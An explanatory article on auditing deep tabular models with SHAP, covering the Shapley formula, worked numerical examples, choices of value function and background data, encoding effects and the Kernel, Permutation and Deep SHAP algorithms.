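# Auditing a deep tabular model with SHAP: how the values are computed, how far they can be trusted, and why they are not causal effects

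## What a SHAP audit of a tabular neural network asks

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, called its attribution. The attribution is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The attributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output.

Auditors use SHAP values to check what a model has learned from its training data. They usually look for specific faults, such as a column that leaks the answer, a harmless-looking column that stands in for race or sex, or a known risk factor that moves the prediction in the wrong direction. With a linear regression, a reviewer can look for these faults in the list of coefficients, one per column. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights and no such list. SHAP gives a number for each column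 of each record, and people tend to read these numbers like coefficients, which is not always safe.

### Neural networks that read tables

A deep tabular model predicts an outcome from one row of a table, with named columns such as speed limit, light condition and driver age. Numeric columns are usually rescaled first, and categories are converted to embeddings, short lists of numbers that the network adjusts during training. The network's layers then combine the columns into one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. SHAP explains one number at a time, so the auditor first picks a class, such as severe injury, and decides whether to explain its probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

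The simplest of these networks is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of blocks that each multiply their input by a matrix of weights and set negative results to zero. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) compared MLPs with a design it introduced, the FT-Transformer. This model turns each column's value into a vector, by multiplying a learned vector by the value if the column is numeric or looking up a learned vector if it is categorical. Transformer layers, the same kind that language models use, then mix these vectors with an extra vector that belongs to no column, and the model makes its prediction from that extra vector.

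TabNet (Arık and Pfister, 2019) processes a row in several steps and adds up their outputs. At each step, a mask selects the columns to use by assigning them weights that sum to one, many of them zero. The masks also serve as a built-in measure of feature importance, but they differ from SHAP values. Arık and Pfister note that a mask weight would correspond to a feature's importance only if the processing after it were linear, which it is not.

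Unlike all of these, TabPFN needs no training on the user's data. Its developers train it in advance on synthetic tables, and it then takes the user's whole training table as input along with the row to predict. The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million parameters that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns and leads the standard TabArena benchmark. Tuned ensembles of MLPs still do best on very large tables and on data where the test rows come from later dates or from groups absent in training, so an auditor may well meet either kind of model.

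### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a rule for dividing the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used it to explain individual classifications, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) then found that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of that form that meet three conditions they considered desirable, and named the result SHAP.

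A game in this sense is any rule v that assigns a number to every subset of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on who comes to work. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the profit with that employee minus the profit without. It varies with who else is there, so the Shapley value averages it. For player i among d players:

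$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the full set of players, and S runs over every subset that leaves out i. If the players arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is i's average contribution on arrival, over all d! orders.

In a tabular model, the players are the columns, and a coalition is a subset of columns treated as present. Chen and colleagues point out that a model alone does not define a game, because a network requires a value in every column and has no natural output for a partial row. Someone has to choose a value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only the coalition is present. The usual choices fill in the missing columns with values from a set of reference records, called the background dataset,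 and different choices can give different attributions. When no columns are present, the value function returns the base value, which is the model's average output over the background dataset.

Four properties single out the formula:

- Additivity: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the base value plus all attributions equals the prediction. Other names for this are efficiency and local accuracy.
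- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. When a model averages the outputs of five networks, its attributions are the average of the five sets.

Sarpong and Commey use "additivity" for the last of these, so the term's meaning depends on the author. Shapley himself used three axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. He needed no separate axiom for players who contribute nothing, because his version of efficiency already covers them.

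The proof that only the Shapley formula satisfies all four properties is short. Some games have value 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the null-player property gives zero to everyone outside T, and symmetry and additivity give each member of T an equal share, 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so linearity extends the result to all games. The proof takes the value function v as given, however, so two auditors who choose different value functions can both satisfy all four properties and still report different numbers for the same prediction.

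### Two features, worked through

Suppose a network estimates the risk of severe injury in a crash from only two columns, lighting and speed limit, and we apply it to a crash in the dark on a road with a high speed limit.

| Columns present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| speed limit | 0.20 |
| darkness | 0.15 |
| both | 0.35 |

The first row is the base value, the model's average output when it receives no information about this particular crash. It does not describe a daytime crash on a slow road.

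Adding the speed limit first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it after darkness raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.35, a contribution of 0.20. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. Darkness contributes 0.05 when added first and 0.15 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.10. The two values sum to 0.25, which is 0.35 minus 0.10, as additivity requires.

The uniqueness argument gives the same numbers. The speed limit alone adds 0.10 and darkness alone adds 0.05. Another 0.10 of risk appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. The speed limit's 0.15 is therefore the average of the 0.10 it adds alone and the 0.20 it adds when darkness is already present. An auditor who reads 0.15 as "the effect of the speed limit in this model" misses the most interesting thing about the model, which is that the speed limit adds twice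 as much risk in the dark.

The attributions also depend on the scale. If we convert the four risks to log-odds, the attributions become 0.963 and 0.615, which sum to 1.578. The joint part falls from 40 percent of the total on the probability scale to about 19 percent.

### From one crash to a ranking

SHAP values are local, meaning each applies to a single record. Most audit reports lead with a global ranking, which averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over all records so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel. This average discards much of the information in the local values, as can be seen even in a linear model. If the features of such a model are independent, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's attribution as its weight times its deviation from its mean.

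Suppose that in 1,000 crash records, a motorcycle flag with a weight of 0.20 is on in 50 and an afternoon flag with a weight of 0.04 is on in 500. The motorcycle flag's SHAP value is 0.19 in the 50 records where it is on and −0.01 in the other 950, for a mean absolute value of 0.019. The afternoon flag's SHAP value is always 0.02 or −0.02, for a mean absolute value of 0.020. The afternoon flag therefore ranks higher, although in the 50 records where the motorcycle flag is on, it moves the prediction nearly ten times as far as the afternoon flag does. The motorcycle flag's mean absolute value would still be 0.019 if its weight were −0.20, meaning that motorcycles lowered the predicted injury risk. Because a bar chart of global importance cannot reveal a wrong sign like this, the auditor also needs to plot the local values against the feature's values.

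### What auditors look for

Leakage, where an input contains the answer, is the fault that a global ranking shows best. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) examined the first release of their own water-monitoring dataset. A threshold rule had produced the quality label from eight sensor columns, and the inputs included all eight, along with twenty altered copies of four of them. An MLP scored 0.976 and a random forest 0.994 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally and has a maximum of 1. *AquaSense-ICS* applied SHAP to a forest, not to the neural network, and ranked temperature first, the dissolved-solids reading second and a rescaled copy of temperature third. This ranking fits leakage, but a sound model might also rank a sensor first. The stronger evidence was the labelling rule, plus a decision tree that recovered the label from the eight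 columns with 99.5 percent accuracy.

Proxies for a protected trait are harder to audit. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the neutral-looking columns that can carry the same information as the trait, so deleting the trait from the table does not remove that information from the model. If the trait is kept, a low SHAP value for it does not rule out a disparity. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a network of about 4,000 parameters to predict high income from US census records. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.010 on the log-odds scale, against 0.891 for years of education. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of high-income predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. They suspect that correlated columns account for the difference, but they did not trace which ones.

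For a linear model with independent features, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that the protected feature's Shapley values give an exact test of equal treatment. Without independence, the test can fail. In the paper's counterexample, the protected feature is the square of another column, x₁, and the model uses only x₁, so it ignores the protected feature. But people whose protected feature is 4 have x₁ at 2 or −2, while those whose protected feature is 0 have x₁ at 0, so the groups get different predictions. An auditor looking for proxies therefore has to examine the other columns and compare predictions across groups.

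An audit can also check whether any feature moves the predictions in the wrong direction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC (the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A rule-based system trained on the same kind of data had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death, and the team assumed the networks had learned it too. They could have repaired that fault, but they had no way to see what others the networks contained, so they used logistic regression. Signed SHAP values offer a way to look for such faults, because they show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction.

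### Three ways to doubt a SHAP value

Fidelity is whether the reported SHAP values match the model's exact Shapley values. Computing exact values requires the model's output for all 2^d coalitions of its d columns, which is impractical beyond about 20 columns for a general network. Most tools therefore estimate the values, and the estimates can be wrong. Checking that the attributions sum correctly does little to catch these errors, because the widely used KernelSHAP estimator forces the values to sum correctly even when they are individually wrong.

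One question in a SHAP audit is whether the results are repeatable. The values may change when the explainer is rerun or when the network is retrained from another random starting point. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two strongly correlated features have similar importance and one is a proxy for a protected trait, an audit of a single trained model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half. It gives the example of a ZIP code that ranks third in one training run and eighth in the next. Checking that the SHAP values are faithful to the model doesn't solve this problem, because each ranking may be right about its own network.

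A SHAP audit also has to ask whether the values describe the world as well as the model. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution, which divides a prediction among the features, from a causal effect, which is what happens when someone changes a feature. The asthma rule shows how much the two can differ. Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked. A negative SHAP value for asthma could match the network exactly and recur after every retraining, but a doctor who took it as a reason to send these patients home would be denying them the care that lowered their death rate.

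## What it means for a feature to be absent

In the two-column crash example, the predicted risk was 0.20 when only the speed limit was present. Since a network needs a value in every column, that number depends on what was put in the lighting column. The usual approach is to fill the column with several values in turn and average the outputs. Each rule for choosing these values defines a different quantity, so running an estimator for longer cannot remove a difference between two rules.

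### Three filling rules

Let x be the row to explain, x_S its values in the columns of the coalition S, and S̄ the absent columns. The simplest rule copies the absent values from one fixed row r, called the reference:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

The choice of r can greatly change the SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), neither column adds anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. If the reference is (1, 0), the first column has the same value in the input and the reference, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1.

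The marginal value function averages over the m rows b⁽¹⁾, …, b⁽ᵐ⁾ of a background dataset instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The values for the absent columns all come from the same background row, so they are consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the values of the present columns. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that, because Shapley values are linear, marginal SHAP values are the average of the single-reference values over the background rows. A single-reference value compares the record being explained with one background row.

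The conditional value function averages only over cases that share the present values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Much of the SHAP literature calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The two give the same values when the columns are independent, which is rare in real tables.

The conditional version is much harder to compute. If some columns are continuous, almost no record matches x_S exactly, so a second model has to estimate the absent values from the present ones, and its errors affect the attributions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then assumed independent columns to make them computable, so KernelSHAP returns marginal values by default. Papers still differ on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional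 form as standard, while *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses marginal values because conditional ones take too much computation.

### A column the network never uses

Suppose a network computes f = x₁ and ignores its second column, x₂. Both columns are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.8. We explain the prediction at (1, 1).

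| Columns present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Marginal filling draws x₁ from the whole background, where its average is 0. Conditional filling draws x₁ from cases where x₂ = 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 those cases have an average x₁ of 0.8.

With the marginal function, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 1 and 0. With the conditional function, x₁ adds 1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.6. The unused column x₂ adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.4.

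At a correlation of 1, conditional SHAP would split the credit equally between the two features, and the split would be the same for a network that used only x₂. An auditor therefore cannot use conditional SHAP to determine which of two duplicate columns a network uses.

The effect also appears in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) fitted a linear model to a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave credit to body mass index, because body mass index correlates with the columns in the model.

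Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional version for this reason. They treat the network as a causal system in which the input values cause the output, however lighting, speed and injury are related on the road. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them to chosen values and leaves the others alone. Those others, the absent features, keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal formula. Conditioning instead treats a high x₂ as evidence of a high x₁, so the average output changes even though nobody has changed x₁.

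On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP values by the quantity they used as an approximation, so the software was right and the theory was wrong. The argument is about how the network's output depends on its inputs, not about causes in the world. Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, and the marginal values had smaller errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured error against each column's weight times its deviation from the mean, which is exactly what marginal SHAP returns for a linear model.

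### Rows that cannot occur

Marginal filling has the opposite fault of evaluating the network on unrealistic rows. Suppose half the background crashes happened on residential streets with a 25 mph limit and half on interstates with a 70 mph limit. To explain a residential crash, the calculation keeps "residential" and draws the limit from the background, so half the time it evaluates the network on a residential street with a 70 mph limit. The training data contained no such rows, so the network was never trained to give sensible outputs for them.

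Two networks could both predict a risk of 0.05 for every real crash on a residential street and 0.25 for every real crash on an interstate. Both also output 0.05 for an interstate with a 25 mph limit. They differ only on a residential street with a 70 mph limit, where network A outputs 0.25 and network B outputs 0.90. Both have a base value of 0.15, so each network's attributions for a residential crash must sum to −0.10.

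| SHAP value | Road type | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, marginal | 0 | −0.10 |
| Network B, marginal | +0.16 | −0.26 |
| Either network, conditional | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An auditor of network B would read that a residential street raises the risk by 16 percentage points, although every residential crash in the data gets the lower prediction. The whole difference comes from an output that no real crash will trigger. The conditional values are the same for both networks because they depend only on rows that occur.

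Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid marginal values, especially for neural networks, whose outputs can be erratic far from the training data. They tested marginal values on synthetic data with 20 columns, where each outlier was known to be an outlier because its first five columns broke a pattern that the other rows followed. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found every outlier, but the marginal values failed to rank those five columns highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds of cases at the highest noise level. Conditional values did far better, but Frye and colleagues had generated the data and could sample the conditional distribution directly, whereas an auditor would have to estimate it.

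*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, from models of Boston house prices. The average price in the data is about 22.5, in thousands of dollars. For one house, a linear regression with interaction terms predicted 6.0, and the SHAP value of the property-tax column was 448. One of the filled rows behind that value had a predicted price of about −1,000. In the same analysis of a small neural network and a random forest, impossible rows had little effect. The damage from marginal filling thus depends on the model, and an auditor can check for it in the same way, by plotting the predictions on the filled rows behind the largest attributions and looking for any far outside the range of predictions on real rows.

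Absent features can also be filled in without creating impossible rows. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) looks for rules in the table, such as age determining life stage, and fills in absent features only with values that obey them. In its loan example, ordinary filling combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older", and life stage ranked first with a SHAP value of +0.23. Enforcing the rules reduced that value to exactly zero and put age first. The paper computes every value exactly, so sampling error does not explain the change.

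The +0.23 is only partly the artifact that Lee and colleagues call it. Marginal filling would have given zero to a column that the classifier ignored, so the classifier's output changes with life stage on at least some of the filled rows. That dependence would matter if the two columns ever disagreed in a live system, say after a data-entry error.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal values are "true to the model", because they credit only the columns the model uses. Conditional values are "true to the data", because they spread credit over all the columns that carry the relevant information. The researchers give one example where marginal values work better and another where conditional values do.

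The first is credit. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default. For each applicant they ranked the columns by SHAP value, then changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the average applicant's value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because conditional SHAP can give credit to columns that the model ignores, and changing those does nothing. This result was nearly guaranteed, because marginal SHAP measures the effect of setting a column to its mean when the model's log-odds are linear. It still shows why conditional values would poorly serve a rejected applicant who wants to know what affected the bank's model.

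The other example is from biology. It uses measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, calculated as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. A lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, including some that affect the response. Conditional values give credit to the dropped genes, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the true 40 than marginal values did. This suits a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, who cares about which genes matter and hardly at all about this particular lasso. But elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated columns, did about as well with marginal values, and it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

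Frye and colleagues explain that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional value for a coalition of columns approaches the true probability of the outcome given those columns alone. The attribution then measures how well each column predicts the outcome, regardless of which columns the model uses. They confirmed this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten columns, and measuring how much accuracy each column added. The results matched the conditional values of a single forest.

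The marginal version is the better default for a model audit because the auditor wants to know what this network does with its inputs. With marginal filling, a non-zero value proves that the output changes with that column on some filled row. A non-zero conditional value does not prove this, as the 0.4 for x₂ showed. Conditional values also depend on a second model, which would need its own audit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reach the same conclusion for most uses of explainable AI.

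Marginal values can miss discrimination that works through proxies. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict high income, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the sex column changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of people, and its marginal value for sex was zero. That zero is correct by the marginal standard, because the network no longer responds to the sex column. The conditional values hardly changed, since the other columns still carried most of the same information. An auditor who suspects proxies can also compute conditional values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that checking which columns correlate with the protected trait can work too.

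Benchmarks have not identified a single best definition of absence either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions on logistic regressions and boosted trees, and none was best on every measure. Definitions that concentrated credit on a few columns also tended to produce attributions that changed more when the input changed slightly.

### Whom the record is compared with

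After choosing marginal values, the auditor still has to choose the background rows. In the network f = x₁, a record with x₁ = 1 has a SHAP value of +1 for x₁ if the background average of x₁ is 0, and −0.5 if it is 1.5. Both values are correct, but they are relative to different populations.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show how the choice of background data changes an explanation, using an MLP that predicts death within fifteen years from health-survey data. When a 74-year-old man was compared with everyone in the survey, age and sex dominated the explanation. When he was compared with other older men, his age mattered less, his sex not at all, and his physical activity much more, because he was more active than most men his age. They recommend grouping the background data by traits people cannot change, such as age and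 sex, which may also reduce the number of unrealistic rows.

If every background row has the same sex as the person, filling in absent features from the background never changes the sex column, so its SHAP value is zero however heavily the network relies on it. An auditor checking whether the network uses a protected trait needs a background in which that trait varies.

The choice of background can also reverse the sign of an attribution. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained the prediction for one loan applicant, who had defaulted, against three background populations. Against all applicants, or against those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important column. Against other defaulters, late payments and the use of available credit overtook it, and the attribution for credit use changed sign. They also found a sign change in a model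 of football players' market value. A goalkeeper's score of 82 for reflexes raised his predicted value against all players, raised it less against all goalkeepers, and lowered it against the best goalkeepers.

An audit report therefore has to name the population the background rows come from and state how many rows were used. The number matters because a small random background adds noise.

### Probability or log-odds

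Converting to log-odds changed the balance between attributions in the two-column crash example, and it can also reverse their order. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a made-up model that adds 1 to the log-odds when column A is above 0 and 100 when column B is above 1.5. Neither condition holds in the record being explained. On the log-odds scale, A gets −0.51 and B gets −6.0, because B's rare but enormous effect is missing. On the probability scale, A gets −0.113 and B only −0.027, because adding 100 to the log-odds can raise a probability only as far as 1.

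Log-odds stretch changes near certainty far more than probabilities do. Going from 98 to 99.99 percent takes 5.3 units of log-odds, while going from 50 to 60 percent takes 0.4. The choice of scale also affects how features appear to interact. In a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its features, a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale depends only on its own value, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows. On the probability scale, it also depends on the values of all the other features. An auditor looking for interactions inside the network should use log-odds, because converting scores to probabilities creates additional interactions. Probabilities are the better choice when the audit concerns people near a decision threshold, because the threshold applies to probabilities.

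### How the columns are encoded

Data preparation can also change the attributions. Categorical features are often one-hot encoded for an MLP, which replaces each feature with one yes/no column per category. SHAP then treats each column as a separate player. Marginal filling can take "residential: yes" from the record and "interstate: yes" from a background row, giving a street two types, or it can produce a street with no type. Treating the whole block as one player, present or absent together, avoids this. An FT-Transformer has less of a problem because it takes each categorical feature as a single column.

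One-hot encoding also splits a categorical feature's credit among its columns. A non-smoker's low predicted risk may get one contribution from "smoker: no" being on and another from "smoker: yes" being off. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds up the SHAP values of these columns to measure the feature's total influence. The sum is a reasonable summary, but it need not equal the value the columns would get if they were treated as a single player.

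Their main finding is that grouping a feature's values can change how important the feature appears. They trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict incomes above $50,000. When they put age into bins and retrained the model, age moved by as much as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Part of that shift may be real, because retraining on age bands produces a different model. In another experiment, they kept the trained model and changed only the data given to the explainer, replacing each age with the median of its bin, using twelve equal-width bins. For one person, age fell from first place, with a SHAP value of 0.99, to fifth, with 0.37. On data about public health coverage, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

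A company that wanted to hide its use of age could search for the bin edges that make age look least important, and Hwang and colleagues showed that such a search works. The manipulation can be detected, though, because the attributions no longer match every decision. With five bins on the income data, they added up to the model's original decision for only about 93 percent of people and to the opposite decision for the rest. The study tested only boosted trees, whose outputs jump at particular ages, so a neural network with a smoother response may be less sensitive to the bins. In either case, the auditor can rule out this manipulation by computing SHAP values on the exact columns that the deployed network receives and checking that they add up to its actual predictions.

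## Computing SHAP values for a neural network

Once an auditor has chosen a value function and a background dataset, the exact SHAP values are fixed. Four algorithms are commonly used to compute them for neural networks. Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP need only the network's outputs and estimate the values by random sampling. Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP also run a backward pass through the network, like the one used in training. They are much faster, but can have errors that more computing time doesn't remove.

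### What an exact answer costs

Exact marginal SHAP values require the network's output for every coalition on every background row. For one record with ten columns and 100 background rows, the network must process 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 rows. A small MLP that processes a million rows per second finishes in about a tenth of a second.

Each extra column doubles the computing time. With twenty columns, the same MLP needs nearly two minutes per record, so 10,000 records take twelve days. With forty columns there are about 1.1 trillion coalitions, and a single record takes three and a half years. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of estimators that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method avoids this growth for every model.

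Decision trees are an exception. A tree sends each row through tests on single columns until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed output. Whether a partly filled row reaches a given leaf depends only on the columns tested on the way there. TreeSHAP uses this to compute each leaf's contribution to each SHAP value, then adds up the contributions. For marginal values the result is exact, and the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background rows.

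TreeSHAP doesn't work on a neural network because a network has no leaves. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so after the first layer of an MLP every intermediate number can depend on every column, and no short list of single-column tests determines the output. An auditor could train a tree model to imitate the network and run TreeSHAP on that, but the exact values would then describe the tree model, including its errors in imitating the network. Chen and colleagues recommend tree models for tabular data partly because they are much easier to explain.

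### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show where the algorithms disagree:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

The unit subtracts the second column from the first and applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose we explain the output at (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the only background row.

| Columns present | Row the network sees | Output |
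|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 1 |

Adding x₁ first raises the output by 2, and adding it after x₂ raises it by 1, so its exact Shapley value is 1.5. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, because the ReLU turns −1 into 0. Adding it after x₁ lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The two values sum to 1, which is the difference between the prediction and the base value.

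### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP grew out of LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by altering the record many times and fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on the altered copies. The LIME developers chose the weights of that fit by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights makes the coefficients of the linear model equal to the Shapley values. This turns a sum over all coalitions into a regression, which an auditor can run on a sample of them:

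1. Draw a coalition S at random.
2. Fill the absent columns from each background row in turn, run the network on the filled rows and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. After drawing enough coalitions, find the numbers φ₀, …, φ_d that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

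The weight π(S), the "kernel" in the name, is largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten columns, a coalition of one or nine columns has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times the weight of a coalition of five (0.0014). Small coalitions show what a column does almost alone, and large ones show what it adds when nearly everything else is known. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces φ₀ to equal the base value and the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the base value. The software builds in both conditions before solving the regression.

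In the two-column network, x₁ alone and x₂ alone each have a weight of 1/2. The regression has to bring φ₁ as close as possible to 2 and φ₂ to 0 while keeping their sum at 1. The best fit is φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = −0.5, which are the exact SHAP values.

Kernel SHAP's running time depends on how many coalitions the auditor chooses to evaluate. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) gives the default as 2d + 2,048 for d columns. With up to eleven columns, this covers every coalition, so Kernel SHAP can return exact values. With forty columns, it covers 2,128 of 1.1 trillion. With 100 background rows, those 2,128 coalitions take 212,800 network runs per record, or about a fifth of a second on the MLP above.

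The remaining error is mostly sampling noise. The estimates approach the exact values as the number of coalitions grows, and according to Chen and colleagues' survey, tests have found no noticeable bias even with a moderate number of coalitions. Pairing each coalition with its complement (the columns it leaves out) reduces the noise without adding computation. In the survey's own tests, this paired version converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 columns.

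On a dataset with 280 columns, the best methods estimated each column separately and used more samples for columns whose contributions varied a lot. Irrelevant columns may be the reason. Adding 100 useless columns to the ten-column dataset slowed convergence, but least for methods that could move samples to other columns. All of these tests used boosted trees, because TreeSHAP computes their exact SHAP values for comparison. Networks may need more samples if they have stronger interactions between columns.

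Kernel SHAP can penalise non-zero attributions in its regression, which reduces noise but adds bias by pulling small values towards zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues (in their 2021 paper on series of models) found that Kernel SHAP's attributions resembled those of another sampling method on some images but not others, and they suggested the package's default penalty as a possible cause. In an audit, the penalty could make a column that the network uses slightly appear unused, so the auditor should turn the penalty off or report it.

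### Permutation SHAP

Permutation SHAP follows the definition of the Shapley value more directly. It starts from a background row and puts the columns in a random order. It then replaces the background values with the record's values, one column at a time, and runs the network after each replacement. A column's attribution is the change in output caused by its replacement, averaged over many orders and all the background rows.

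Each order starts at the background row's output and ends at the record's prediction, so the changes always add up to the difference between the two. As with Kernel SHAP, the values therefore pass an additivity check no matter how few orders are used. In the two-column network, the order x₁, x₂ gives x₁ a value of 2 and x₂ a value of −1, while the order x₂, x₁ gives them 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 1, but the correct values are the averages, 1.5 and −0.5.

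One order over forty columns passes through 41 coalitions, counting the empty and full ones. Each output in between serves as the "after" of one column and the "before" of the next, which roughly halves the number of network runs compared with sampling each column separately. The usual refinement is to go through every order backwards as well. This adds 39 coalitions, because both directions share the empty and full ones. The total is 80 coalitions, or 8,000 network runs with 100 background rows. Ten orders used in both directions take about 78,000 runs, because they all share the same empty and full coalitions.

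The reverse order removes the error from pairwise interactions. For any two columns, the first comes before the second in exactly one of the two orders, so each gets half of their interaction effect, which is the share the Shapley formula assigns. For a given background row, one order and its reverse therefore give the exact values if the network's output contains only single-column effects and pairwise interactions, and noise comes only from interactions among three or more columns.

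The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times the computation. Because the pairs are independent, a standard error for each attribution is easy to calculate from the spread between their results. Chen and colleagues point out that this calculation is harder for the regression in Kernel SHAP. A standard error of this kind covers only the sampling. How much explanations vary between reruns and between retrained networks is a later topic.

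### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP avoids coalitions altogether. It adapts DeepLIFT, a method that compares two runs of a network, one on the record and one on a reference row, and traces the difference in output back to the inputs. For each background row:

1. Run the network on the record and on the background row, and save the value of every unit in both runs.
2. Give each activation function a multiplier, which is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. A linear layer's multipliers are its weights.
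3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths, as in the chain rule for derivatives.
4. Multiply each column's total by the difference between the record's value and the background row's value.

The attributions are averages over the background rows. Computing them takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per background row, regardless of the number of coalitions. When Wang and colleagues timed the methods on networks with 16 columns, Kernel SHAP at its default setting took 9 to 17 times as long.

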